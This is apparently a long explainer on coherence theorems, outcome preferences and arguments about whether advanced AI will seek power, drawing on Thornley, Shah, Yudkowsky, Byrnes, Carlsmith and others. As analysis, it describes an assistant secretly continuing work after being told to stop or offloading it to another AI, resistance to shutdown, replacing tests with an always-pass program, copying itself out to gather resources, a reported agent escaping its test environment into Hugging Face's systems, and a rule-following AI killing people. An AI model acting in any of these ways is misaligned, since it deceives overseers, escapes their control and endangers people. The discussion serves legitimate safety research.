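In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility, though people often appeal to such theorems. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but the theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Connecting the two would require showing that an agent that violates any of the axioms is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and Thornley thinks this is false for the completeness axiom.

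Suppose Omar is choosing between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, and has no preference. If he were exactly indifferent, adding $10 to the mountain holiday would make him prefer it. It doesn't, so his preferences are incomplete. He prefers the mountains with $10 to the mountains without it, but he has no preference between either of these and the sea.

A trader might try to exploit this. Omar has the mountain holiday and $10, and agrees to swap them for the sea holiday, since he doesn't prefer what he has. For the same reason, he then agrees to swap the sea holiday for the mountain holiday without the $10, so he ends up where he started but $10 poorer. He can avoid this loss by never accepting something worse than an option he has already turned down. Under this rule, he could still swap for the sea holiday, but he would then refuse the mountain holiday without the $10. He wouldn't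 have to decide whether he prefers the mountains or the sea.

The rule makes Omar's choice depend on an offer that is no longer available. In the theory of dynamic choice, this makes the rule non-consequentialist, like the resolute choice of the person who takes an addictive drug once and then stops as planned. People who think a rational agent should consider only what lies ahead will reject the rule, but they need a reason other than lost money, because Omar doesn't lose any.

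A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called its title plainly wrong and said that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible arguments that incomplete preferences lead to losses. The complaint about the title is partly fair, since the theorems do exist and people commonly call them coherence theorems. But Thornley doesn't have to show that completeness is irrational. He only needs one good way for an agent with incomplete preferences to avoid losses, because he is answering the claim that a capable agent *must* have complete preferences or suffer for it.

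Shah's claim that every agent maximizes some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that a capable agent need not, because the two claims are about different things. Shah's function describes what Omar does in each situation, and some function will always fit that. Thornley asks whether a function fits Omar's preferences among holidays, and none does. An AI might have a gap like Omar's between staying on and shutting down. If a small bribe didn't make it prefer either option, it might not give up anything to stay on.

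### The argument resumes in 2026

Yudkowsky replied under Shah's post in 2026 that he thought Shah had completely missed the point. He argued that in almost any training environment that grades an AI on later outcomes, an AI that runs in circles like Dana will get worse grades, and training will change it. Evolution did the same to animals, which is why in daily life they mostly behave as if they rank the things they want. Someone could object that the AI might have an infinitely strong preference for histories with circular trades. Yudkowsky answered that training would remove such a preference.

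As evidence, Yudkowsky mentioned Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agent running on OpenAI models pursued a cybersecurity benchmark so aggressively that it escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too disorganized to do this.

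Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason we have to fill in. The second is that *if* outcomes are what matters to it, a highly competent agent will seek power and resources. Shah's point was only that we can't leave out the first part. An agent might want to act at random without looking ahead, and the better it satisfied that desire, the less it would plan.

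The commenter accepted that training can supply the missing reason, and said that developers were already doing this, especially by rewarding AI for answers that a program can verify as correct. They thought we should strongly expect powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But nobody has proved that it must, and they considered the possibility that it might not important for anyone trying to make AI safe. They thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume, without argument, that the agent cares about outcomes. They suspected that this was a gap in his thinking rather than a simplification for beginners, but admitted that they might be wrong.

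One participant said that "coherence arguments" covers a wide range of arguments, many of which do support goal-directed behaviour, and that critics keep narrowing the category to make it easier to refute. The commenter who had divided the argument in two replied that Yudkowsky was combining a forecast that developers will keep rewarding AI for results over long tasks with a claim that agents good at steering toward outcomes will act like utility maximizers. People normally call only the second a coherence argument. It would be strange to call an agent incoherent if it perfectly satisfies preferences that aren't about outcomes. We could define "coherent" as "good at bringing about future outcomes", but then coherent agents would be goal-directed by definition.

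To show how much depends on what agents want, the commenter imagined a class of high-school students who run a pretend stock market. The students want prices to match their favourite funny numbers and don't care about making pretend money, so nobody takes the many easy profits available. The reply was that these students would soon run out of money and anyone who traded sensibly would then dominate, so markets push toward coherence even if nobody in them wants to be coherent.

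Going broke might not change what the students want, but it would end their influence on prices, because a market gives influence to whoever has money. Training does something similar if it gives an AI high grades for results, and then Yudkowsky's conclusion is plausible. But his reply is then an argument for the premise that Shah said was missing. And training has no effect on a strange preference that never lowers the AI's grades. The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that an AI can pursue a result in an organized way within one task. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor whom Stokel-Walker quotes, thought that the agent had simply done what it was asked to do, by cheating. Neither description requires the agent to want anything once the test is over.

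### "Everything maximizes something"

Shah's construction can also make the argument about AI look weaker than it is, because if every behaviour maximizes some utility function, calling a real AI a utility maximizer may seem empty. The claim is empty if the speaker writes the function after seeing what the AI does. One commenter called the result the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. But a speaker who names the function in advance can be wrong. For example, if we say that a program maximizes its chance of winning at chess, and it then gives away its queen for nothing, we were mistaken.

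Real machines also can't follow just any policy. A machine with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step would have more than 10⁸⁹ possible histories by step 150, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No machine could store a separate, arbitrary decision for each history, so it has to use rules that cover many histories at once. The researcher who had suggested the repair to Shah's construction hoped that considerations like this would preserve most of the argument that intelligent machines will have goals. They do exclude the vast majority of policies, but "do whatever wins" is only one of the short rules that a machine could still follow. A random number generator is simple too, and so is another of Shah's examples, an agent that always takes the option labelled "A".

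Shah agreed that the claim has content if we know what a system would do in situations that never arise. For example, researchers could offer an AI the choices Allais devised. If it gave the usual human answers, no utility function over sums of money would describe its choices. Anyone who had said otherwise would have to withdraw that claim or treat winning the same sum in different circumstances as different outcomes.

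Shah does expect some AI systems to have goals. He expects a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. He also thinks that deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train large neural networks, is likely to produce strongly goal-directed systems. His twitching robot is a reason not to infer goals from a utility function alone, but it gives no reason to expect similar behavior from a network that developers have rewarded for months for getting results.

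## The view that caring about outcomes is a separate premise which training may supply

Rewarding a network for results over months will make it better at getting them, but may or may not make it care about them. Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning future AI that would learn the way human brains do, treats caring about outcomes as a separate premise in the argument about AI risk. He thinks neither intelligence nor coherence supplies it. He also thinks powerful AI will care about outcomes anyway, and that the result will be deadly unless someone invents better methods. He therefore agrees with Shah about the theorems but is almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

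Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, separates outcome preferences, which he calls preferences about future states, from all other kinds, which can also depend on what happens along the way. His example is a restaurant customer who pays a cent for each swap, as Dana did with her fruit, but does it because he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back. "Future" has to mean after the whole course of action is over, and typically long after. Otherwise the waiter's running would also count as a future state, since it comes after the order.

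### Three assistants told to stop

Suppose Maya asks an AI assistant for a market report and, when the report is half done, tells it to stop. The assistant could stop at once, ask whether she is sure and then do as she says, or pretend to stop and finish the report in secret. We can score each option from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to get the report finished, and again on how well it fits the idea of helping Maya the way she wants.

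| Option | Report gets finished | Helps as Maya wants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Ask once, then obey | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Carry on in secret | 90 | 0 | 45 |

When Maya tells the assistant to stop working on the report, it stops at once if its score depends only on helping as it goes. If helping and finishing the report count equally, it asks Maya whether she is sure and then obeys. If finishing the report counts for more than 60% of the total score, including when it is the only thing that counts, the assistant keeps working in secret.

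Giving the first assistant a kinder goal wouldn't solve the problem. Byrnes considers an AI that wants whatever future its human overseer would want. It might resist being switched off, kill the overseer and dissect their brain to find out exactly what future they would have wanted.

The obedient assistant is also easily misdescribed as wanting to help as much as possible over the next year. An assistant that wanted this would have a reason to refuse to stop, because it would lose a year of helping. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks a safe AI should judge each action by whether it follows the instructions, and should obey now even if that means it will be shut down and never obey again.

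A commenter on Byrnes's post described another problem. An AI might want the stop button and its behaviour to match, so that it is off whenever someone has pressed the button. It could achieve this by manipulating people into never pressing it. The commenter thought people want their decision to *cause* the AI to stop, which means the AI has to respect what would happen if they decided differently.

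### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Byrnes's own example of an assistant that wants two things is a paperclip maximizer that people can switch off. It rates each plan by how well it fits the ideas "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then picks one that does well on both.

The word "remain" is essential because an AI that only wanted people to *end up* in control could lock them up now and hand back power in a century. If it wanted them to *remain* in control, it would reject that plan, since they would have no control during that century. Byrnes thinks a machine could learn an idea like this just as people learn the idea of going to a football game, which includes the journey, the match and what happens afterwards.

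Such an AI might consider removing its preference for human control. Byrnes points out that a plan to do so would score badly on that preference, so the AI wouldn't choose it, although it might still lose the preference by accident. He considers it a hard and open question what the AI would do in strange situations where its idea of control breaks down, but he knows of no argument that this problem dooms the approach.

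The proposal is only a sketch, but it shows that an agent can plan years ahead without judging everything by how things turn out. Byrnes cites humans as evidence that such an agent can be very capable, since they care about both outcomes and conduct and have invented rocket engines. He firmly rejects the idea that people could build powerful AI that *never* acts on preferences about the distant future. Much then depends on how strong those preferences are and where they come from.

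### Where outcome preferences could come from

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), starts from the fact that impressive achievements need an explanation. An AI that founded an innovative company and ran it for years could not be choosing its actions at random. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about, or it does what skilled humans would do because it learned to imitate them.

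Training a language model to imitate human text selects for behaviour. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text, and it then writes what it predicts. Byrnes thinks people forget how odd this is. If you see Ahmed queueing for ice cream, you learn that queueing gets you ice cream, but you won't join the queue unless you want some or want to be like Ahmed. A language model doesn't need either desire to copy what people do. It also picks up human-like desires and habits, because those produced the text. These include desires about the future, mixed with the ordinary decency of people who rarely plot against each other.

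In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) illustrates how much of a model's ability he thinks comes from imitation. He imagines asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof, and guesses that the chance of a correct answer is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training and 0.1% after the model has learned to predict text. Training on human ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check raises it to 30%. On these figures, imitation multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷ and the later training by only 300. But that later training turns a model that almost always fails into a useful one, and developers have a strong incentive to do more of it. A reader of his 2026 post objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training.

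Training on human ratings still selects for behaviour, in this case answers that people like. It removes much of the rude and incoherent output that a model learns from the internet. However, a model that is always nice and a model that is nice until betrayal would benefit it give the same answers while raters are watching, so the ratings can't favour either. Byrnes thinks language models mostly seemed decent at this stage because training on human text had already made the always-nice kind much more common.

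Reinforcement learning on checkable results selects for success by any means that the checker accepts. Suppose a model is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, and it can replace the tests with a program that always reports success. A model that only cares about passing will replace them, and one that also cares about doing the job honestly won't. Training then favours the first model's motive as well as its behaviour. If the tests have no such holes, both models earn the same reward, and training is much less likely to favour either. Byrnes compares this to an exchange rate between competence and ruthlessness. Better tests would reduce how much ruthlessness comes with a given gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it. He has also discussed this training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*.

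Code is usually tested soon after the model finishes writing it, so the test most directly rewards caring about immediate results. Step 5 requires preferences about more distant outcomes. Byrnes suggests that an AI could probably do better at almost any local task by secretly sending out a copy of itself to gather resources. Even an AI with only short-term preferences would then have a use for power. But training would reinforce this behaviour only if the copy could get out and the resources arrived in time to improve the score.

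Training on long tasks partly removes that limit. It selects for behaviour that still works after weeks of surprises, and the score depends on events that happen long after most of the actions. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that selecting AI for real-world performance, as judged by human evaluators, will at some level of capability increasingly favour systems that *want* to perform well by that standard. The commenter agrees that short-horizon AI is much less of a problem.

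Byrnes extends this to a very long task. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have developed new sciences and technologies, as humans did. Byrnes thinks the models would have to decide which new ideas to keep by testing their results, or errors would pile up. Continued learning from those tests would dilute whatever decency the models had inherited from human text.

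A reader replied that humans also built up knowledge by seeing what works, and their social instincts kept them from becoming ruthless. Models that imitate people might therefore inherit something like those instincts and keep them too. Byrnes answered that models can imitate someone who has spent a month learning a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself well enough to apply it to an entirely new subject. The comparison with humans is also doubtful because further training can change any part of a network, while a lifetime of learning doesn't rewrite the genes that human social instincts come from.

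Developers may also give AI outcome preferences on purpose. In the kind of AI that Byrnes expects to replace language models, programmers write a reward function, which is code that scores what happens, and the AI's desires form around it. If they intend "it's good if the human is happy", they may get an AI that maximizes the probability that the human is happy, which it could do by drugging people. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" may turn into "it's bad to get caught lying", because the code penalizes only the lies that it detects. In both cases, the programmers are trying to choose the AI's motive with code that scores its behaviour. Byrnes suspects that the human brain avoids this problem because its rewards depend partly on what people are thinking, and he is trying to work out how to write a reward function like that.

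Carlsmith takes deliberate design more seriously than any other route to long-term outcome preferences, because companies will want AI that can pursue results over years. But he sees little commercial demand for AI that wants to shape all the galaxies forever. Companies mostly want AI that pursues a long-term result when someone tells it to. If such an AI spends ten years making money for its owner, it does so because that is what it was told to do, and it doesn't have to want the money for its own sake.

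Competition favours AI systems that gain customers, resources or power, so it can spread a motive only if some system already has it. Byrnes accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. But he doesn't think competition will leave only such single-minded systems, because he expects one AI to get far enough ahead to stop all the others. He is confident that an AI equivalent to a million very fast John von Neumanns could do this, even though von Neumann cared about more than outcomes. The argument from competition is stronger if many systems keep competing. In a talk about the more distant future, Carlsmith argued that good values may be inherently less competitive than "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake.

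None of this shows that language models will definitely become ruthless. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, from June 2026, Byrnes is confident only about superintelligence. He has some sympathy for people who conclude that more capable versions of today's models might or might not turn against us. Developers could stop using faulty tests that reward cheating, limit the amount of reinforcement learning, or follow it with training in which experts spend hours judging each answer. But he complains that many of the people he sympathizes with assume AI will eventually learn on its own without limit, and don't say how it would determine which of its new ideas are right. Whatever it uses to determine this will act as an objective, and he expects enough training on that objective to drive out the model's niceness.

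### Whether mixed motives stay mixed

Some people argue that if training produces an AI that cares about both outcomes and conduct, its preferences about outcomes will override its preferences about conduct as it reflects on what it wants. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated. In his view, people who make this argument often treat "optimization pressure" as a force acting on the AI from outside, although the AI optimizes only what it wants to optimize. They also picture a preference about conduct as a rule the AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. But someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend doesn't look for loopholes in friendship, and may put all their intelligence into it.

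One commenter disagreed, arguing that even a person who gladly keeps a rule will look for ways to achieve their other goals without breaking it, and that some of those ways will look like loopholes to everyone else. The commenter thought friendship was a misleading example because we also care about how our friends' lives go, which is a preference about outcomes. A better comparison might be disgust at picking up insects. You may never want to touch one, but you are happy to hire someone or build a machine to do it.

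The same problem arises when an AI builds its successor. An AI that wants more people to be alive will make sure its successor wants this too, but an AI that merely doesn't want to commit murder *itself* may not object to a successor that would. Byrnes replied that some preferences about how things go are not tied to a particular agent. If an AI wants people to keep control continuously, its successor would violate that preference by taking control just as much as the AI itself would.

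That reply works for his paperclip maximizer, but probably not for a simple rule such as "I don't lie", unless the AI also feels responsible for what its successor says. Byrnes thinks people have a similar notion of responsibility, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is clearly being a bad friend. He doesn't know whether an AI's version would have loopholes.

The commenter also thought Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky never claimed AI could care about nothing but the distant future. People, for example, sometimes pay to visit a theme park even though the money would be useful later. If the commenter is right, Yudkowsky can accept that an AI may have mixed motives, and he and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether the motives concerned with conduct will be strong and stable enough to matter.

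### Amodei's objection

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the danger of AI seriously but objects to people who treat power-seeking as inevitable. He thinks their case tacitly assumes that AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and will pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner". He says his company's researchers have found that its models are much more psychologically complex than that.

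Amodei denies several things in this sentence. "Single" and "narrow" are about how many things the AI wants. "Coherent" means that one utility function fits its choices, which is the claim in step 4. "Clean, consequentialist manner" seems to mean that the AI chooses everything it does for the sake of its goal, so that outcome preferences are its only motive. Amodei doesn't deny that AI reasons about consequences, and he isn't talking about moral theory.

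Amodei doesn't deny goal-directed behaviour either. He accepts a more moderate version of the argument, in which some of an AI's strange behaviours will be coherent, focused and persistent, and some will be destructive. He adds that an AI's behaviour over long periods becomes more coherent as it gets better at long tasks. He considers the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control dangerous enough.

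Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls Amodei's description a straw man and quotes Yudkowsky's answer to it. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples would produce the same result as one that wants only paperclips, and so would one that wants a hundred things. Writers use one goal because it is easier to explain. A more complicated AI might rate each plan by

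2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant mechanical clocks,

and continue in the same way for another hundred terms.

Yudkowsky's answer is a good one to the "single" part of Amodei's objection. But everything in his formula is an object that the AI could make more of if it had more power. A term for not deceiving its users while it works would be different, because gaining power by deceiving them would lower the score. So his answer mostly does not address the "consequentialist manner" part of the objection.

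Mowshowitz responds to that part by arguing that the danger doesn't require consequentialism. Power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, so he thinks even an AI that tried to be virtuous or follow rules would conclude that it should become more powerful. He also expects the psychological complexity to disappear, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations and thinks an advanced enough AI will simply act optimally. But what counts as optimal depends on what the AI cares about. If it cares about not seizing control, greater skill should make it better at avoiding that.

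A commenter on the LessWrong version of the review thought the straw-man accusation was false. Amodei called it a *hidden* assumption, and people can rely on an assumption they would reject if they saw it written down. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objected that Amodei didn't name the critics he had in mind. Stewart also thought that companies building such systems should have to show that the systems are safe, and shouldn't wait for definitive proof of disaster.

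In another discussion of the essay, one participant tried to state the disagreement more precisely by contrasting two programming agents. The first might look for the actions that would maximize the chance that the software gets written, and notice that taking over the world is one of them. The second might write code because training has shaped it to do the things that produce good code. It could follow the argument for taking over the world and find no fault in it, without being motivated to act on it. The participant thought current language models look more like the second agent. Someone replied that this is not very reassuring if other people can build a more powerful system that does seek power.

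### How human-like safe motives must be

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training. Carlsmith thinks this may well be true. He also accepts that if an AI pursues a long-term outcome with enormous power, even a small error in what it wants could make the future almost worthless to us. But he doesn't think we need AI we could trust to run the universe. He wants AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, and he thinks this requires less exact motives.

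To explain why, he compares two AIs. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different idea that leads to the same behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some unusual cases. Two people may also disagree about whether some bizarre act would count as a lie, but if one would be honest in an emergency, the other probably would too. The AI that cares about schmonesty is safe as long as schmonesty rules out the dangerous actions the AI actually gets a chance to take.

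Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with pictures of cats. A program can recognize cats reliably even if its concept of a cat differs slightly from ours. If it searched for the most cat-like image, it might find something that looked nothing like a cat to us, because the search would exploit every difference. He thinks that a rule against lying usually works more like recognizing cats. An honest person rejects the lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, without searching for the most honest action.

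The comparison is persuasive about small errors, but an AI's other goals can also conflict with its idea of honesty. If lying would help it make money, it has a reason to find statements that mislead people without counting as lies. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and considers it one of the two main difficulties for his approach. He also grants that alien motives are harder to predict in new situations, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at having to rely on such motives in machines smarter than people.

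### How much is enough for danger?

An AI doesn't have to care *only* about outcomes to be dangerous. The assistant that wanted both things would have deceived Maya if finishing the report had counted for more than 60% of its score. Even with equal weights, it might become dangerous if it thought of a better plan. For example, it could send its notes to another AI with a request to finish the report, and then stop as Maya asked. This might score 80 for finishing and 60 for helping as she wants, since the assistant does stop. The average is 70, which beats asking her, so the assistant could get around one of its motives without either of them changing.

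Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a large mixture of preferences, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI could always use a little more matter and energy. On this view, an outcome preference need only be present. Carlsmith replies that it also has to outweigh the AI's reluctance to seize power and its fear of failing. We can put his point roughly as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* what the AI would gain compared with its best harmless option, *L* what it would lose by failing, and *I* how much it dislikes the methods it would have to use. The AI has enough reason to try if

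pG − (1 − p)L > I.

If success is certain and the AI can find a method it doesn't mind using, *p* is 1 and *I* is 0, so any gain is enough. If the chance of success is one half, the AI's dislike of the method is 20 and failure would mean a loss of 100, the gain must be more than 140. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume something close to the first case. He considers the second more realistic for the moderately capable AI that could help with safety research, especially if people restrict what it can do.

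The first case is so extreme that even good values don't prevent a takeover. Carlsmith points out that on the classic argument, an AI that wanted exactly the right future would still seize control to bring it about. If it also kept to human ideals of virtue, it would look for a virtuous way to seize control.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. The weaker claim that many goals give an AI *some* reason to want power is fairly easy to accept, but it implies only that *G* is greater than zero in the inequality.

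Developers could try to make *I* infinite by forbidding some actions absolutely. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad idea, because an AI with an absolute rule against lying might refuse any job that carried the slightest chance of it lying. He would give such rules a large but finite weight. Developers would then have to find a weight high enough to stop the AI from seizing power but low enough to leave it useful.

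## Moral theory in arguments about how AI systems will act

People who write about AI often borrow terms from moral philosophy. They may call an AI that follows rules "deontological" and one that pursues results "consequentialist". Deontology is the view that people have duties to do some things and avoid others, and that these duties don't depend mainly on how good the results are. A deontologist might refuse to kill one innocent person to save two.

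None of the six steps requires an AI to hold a moral theory. Moral theory still comes up because some people hope that an AI with good moral rules would be safe, and others worry that an AI with utilitarian opinions would be dangerous.

### "Something like deontology"

In the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo claimed that "something like deontology is a fairly natural way for minds to operate". Yudkowsky replied that if this were true, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be a lot more efficient than they are. Ngo decided that his wording was unhelpful and instead argued that a mind could have the rough goal of obedience just as plausibly as the goal of making paperclips. If developers trained an agent on a large amount of data that rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to constrain it about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains humans. People sometimes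 override that instinct, but he considered a constraint of that strength a pretty good starting point.

Ngo was making a psychological prediction about what kind of goal training would produce, not claiming that obedience is morally right. Yudkowsky treated it as psychology too. He asked whether Ngo meant an instinct as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximize genetic fitness. Humans have no such instinct, although evolution selected for fitness. Ngo answered that our ancestors couldn't understand the concept of genetic fitness, so it made sense that evolution hadn't made them pursue it directly. Yudkowsky said that even so, optimizing hard for one thing tends to produce a desire for something else that was merely correlated with it. For example, an AI trained to be obedient might learn to do whatever earns a high rating from a person, which may not be what the person wants.

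Yudkowsky next argued that rulebooks become unmanageably long, which is a point about efficient thinking. It is a strong argument against an AI that has only rules, but a much weaker one against an AI that has a goal and a few prohibitions, because a rule against lying doesn't have to specify what to do on every occasion. "Obey" is also a short instruction, and an obedient AI can use any amount of foresight to carry out an order.

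Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that the world is complex, and said that nobody could simply replace consequentialism with deontology. He apologized for a "far too general" claim, and said he had made it to find out which kinds of thinking Yudkowsky considered natural. They planned to discuss next time why Yudkowsky thought obedience less natural than paperclips, but when they met again Ngo suggested starting with a different topic.

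Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who read the conversation afterwards, thought deontology was more about coordination than optimization. Agents that follow rules are easier to reason about, so others can trust them more. He thought people are right to want this from bureaucrats and machines, and are happy to accept less competence in return, a "competence tax". Ngo agreed that trust was a good reason to want such agents.

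Tallinn's remark is about predictability. Yudkowsky's argument about rulebooks doesn't refute it, because Tallinn already accepts that rules make an agent less effective. But rules make an agent predictable only to people who know the rules. Anyone can read a tax office's regulations, whereas developers have to infer from an AI's behaviour which rules its training produced.

### Turning a duty into a preference

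Some philosophers would say that the contrast between following rules and pursuing results is empty, because we can restate any rule as a preference about results. They call this "consequentializing" a moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that this works because philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to be everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the act itself. If Abe breaks a promise, the outcome includes his having broken it, and a consequentialist can count that as bad even if nobody is any less happy.

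But suppose that if Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl will each break one, and that if Abe breaks his, they will keep theirs. Most people think Abe should keep his promise. If all broken promises are equally bad, however, he should break it, since one broken promise is better than two. Consequentializers usually deal with this by giving each person their own ranking of outcomes. They argue that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so breaking one should count for more in his ranking than it does in a bystander's. Suppose it counts three times as much:

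| What Abe does | Who breaks a promise | Bystander's score | Abe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps his promise | Bert and Carl | −2 | −2 |
| Breaks his promise | Abe | −1 | −3 |

The bystander should prefer that Abe break his promise, and Abe should prefer to keep it. Abe can then follow the principle "bring about the outcome that ranks highest for you" and still do what a deontologist would tell him to do. If he could prevent four broken promises by breaking his own, giving his own promise a weight of three would no longer be enough. The weight has to exceed the number of other broken promises he could prevent, so no finite weight will give him a rule without exceptions.

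The Footian Procedure, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, works for most moral theories. We find out which acts the theory permits, then rank their outcomes above the outcomes of the acts it forbids. Shah did much the same for his twitching robot when he gave a utility of 1 to whatever the robot was going to do. We have to know what the theory permits or what the robot will do before we can write down the ranking, so we can't learn anything new about either from it.

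The recipe is slightly less general than Shah's. His robot always does something, so one action can always be given a 1. But a moral theory might imply that every available act is wrong, or rank three acts in a circle, as Dana ranked her fruit, and no ordinary ranking can reproduce those results.

Philosophers can also restate rankings as rules. They can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows respect for humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. Similarly, we could describe the paperclip maximizer as strictly following one rule, "always do whatever leads to the most paperclips". That description doesn't show that the maximizer is safe, and for the same reason, restating a machine's rules as a ranking doesn't show that the machine is dangerous.

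Consequentializing is still useful. The philosopher Seth Lazar restates his own deontological theory as a ranking so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when people are uncertain of the facts. Jamie Dreier thinks the original and restated versions of a theory are the same view in different notation, like a temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Others, including W. D. Ross in 1939, have objected that the restatement gets the explanation backwards. They think a broken promise is bad only because breaking promises is wrong.

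The argument about AI depends on what the preferences are about, not on who is right about this. Abe cares about whether he breaks a promise now. Having more money and influence next year wouldn't help him satisfy that preference, so step 5, which holds that power and resources help, doesn't apply to it. It can be called a preference about an "outcome", but not in the sense that step 5 requires.

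### Two ways to bring something about

The philosopher Paul Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, argues that consequentialist ethics gets much of its appeal from theories of action and choice, and that this support is unwarranted. On the standard philosophical account, if I flip a switch because I want light, I want it to be true that the light is on, and I act to make it true. Many philosophers apply this account to every desire, so that wanting to tell the truth is wanting it to be true that I tell the truth. Every action then aims at an outcome, and every reason to act is a reason to promote one. Students who learn this, and learn in economics that rational people maximize utility, will find that consequentialism is the only ethical theory that fits easily with what they already believe.

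Hurley thinks this confuses two meanings of "bring about". If I tell you the truth out of respect, I bring it about that I tell you the truth, but only in the trivial sense in which any successful action brings something about. It doesn't follow that I tell you the truth *in order to* bring about that result, or that the result's value is my reason. Hurley finds a similar confusion in the saying that it is always right to do what is best. Almost everyone can accept this if "best" means what we have most reason to do, but only consequentialists accept that it is always right to do what has the best outcome.

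Hurley also uses the example of voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so if the only reasons to act are reasons to promote outcomes, most people have almost no reason to vote. He thinks this shows that the theory leaves something out, such as the duty to do one's share in a democracy.

Defenders of the standard account reply that every intentional action has some aim, even if it is only to perform the action, as when someone runs just to run. This seems right, but it doesn't help consequentialism much, because someone can have that aim without caring about anything the running leads to.

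Hurley is writing about ethics, law and democracy, but people can make the same mistake about AI. When Ngo distinguished between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world, Yudkowsky answered, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." This is true, since even a printed proof affects whoever reads it, but it doesn't show that the system printed the proof for the sake of those effects. The remark would be equally true of a pocket calculator, so the danger in Yudkowsky's argument depends on his further description of a "powerful unaligned mind" that produces the outputs.

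### Would an AI with moral rules be safe?

If an AI cares only about how it acts now, as Abe does in the example, then step 5 is false of it. Developers might therefore hope to escape the argument by giving AI the right moral rules. *Absolutist AI* (2023) recommends making sure that there are some things an AI would refuse to do for the sake of any goal, since we may know that an advanced AI will pursue its goals effectively without knowing what they are. Some deontologists accept similar absolute limits, holding that no number of cured headaches could justify a killing.

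D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, agrees that deontology looks like the most promising moral theory for this purpose. It is popular, logicians have formalized parts of it, and many versions include strong rules against causing harm. But he argues that an AI could follow a respectable deontological theory and still threaten humanity.

He starts from a principle many deontologists accept, that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits. Parents who have a child create someone who will experience both pleasure and pain. If the child's life will contain five times as much pleasure as pain, most of us would call it a good life. But if the pain counts ten times as much, it outweighs the pleasure, so on this principle it is wrong to have the child. The philosopher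 David Benatar reaches the same conclusion by a somewhat different argument, and accepts that it would be better if humans became extinct.

An AI that believed this might only refuse to help create new people. Most deontologists think each agent's duties concern its own acts. On that view, Abe should not break a promise in order to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, and the AI should not kill everyone who wants children in order to stop them from having any. But D'Alessandro considers an AI that expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to colonize the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds. By killing them, that AI would be preventing its *own* future wrongs.

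Abe's ranking has the same problem. Suppose he can avoid breaking two promises next week only by breaking one today. Each promise he breaks counts as three points against an outcome, so breaking one today adds three points and keeping it adds six. Breaking it therefore ranks higher. Several philosophers think we have a duty to commit a smaller wrong now if that is the only way to avoid committing larger ones later. An AI that agreed with them might find it an easy choice to disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today if they would otherwise make it help create 10²³ more.

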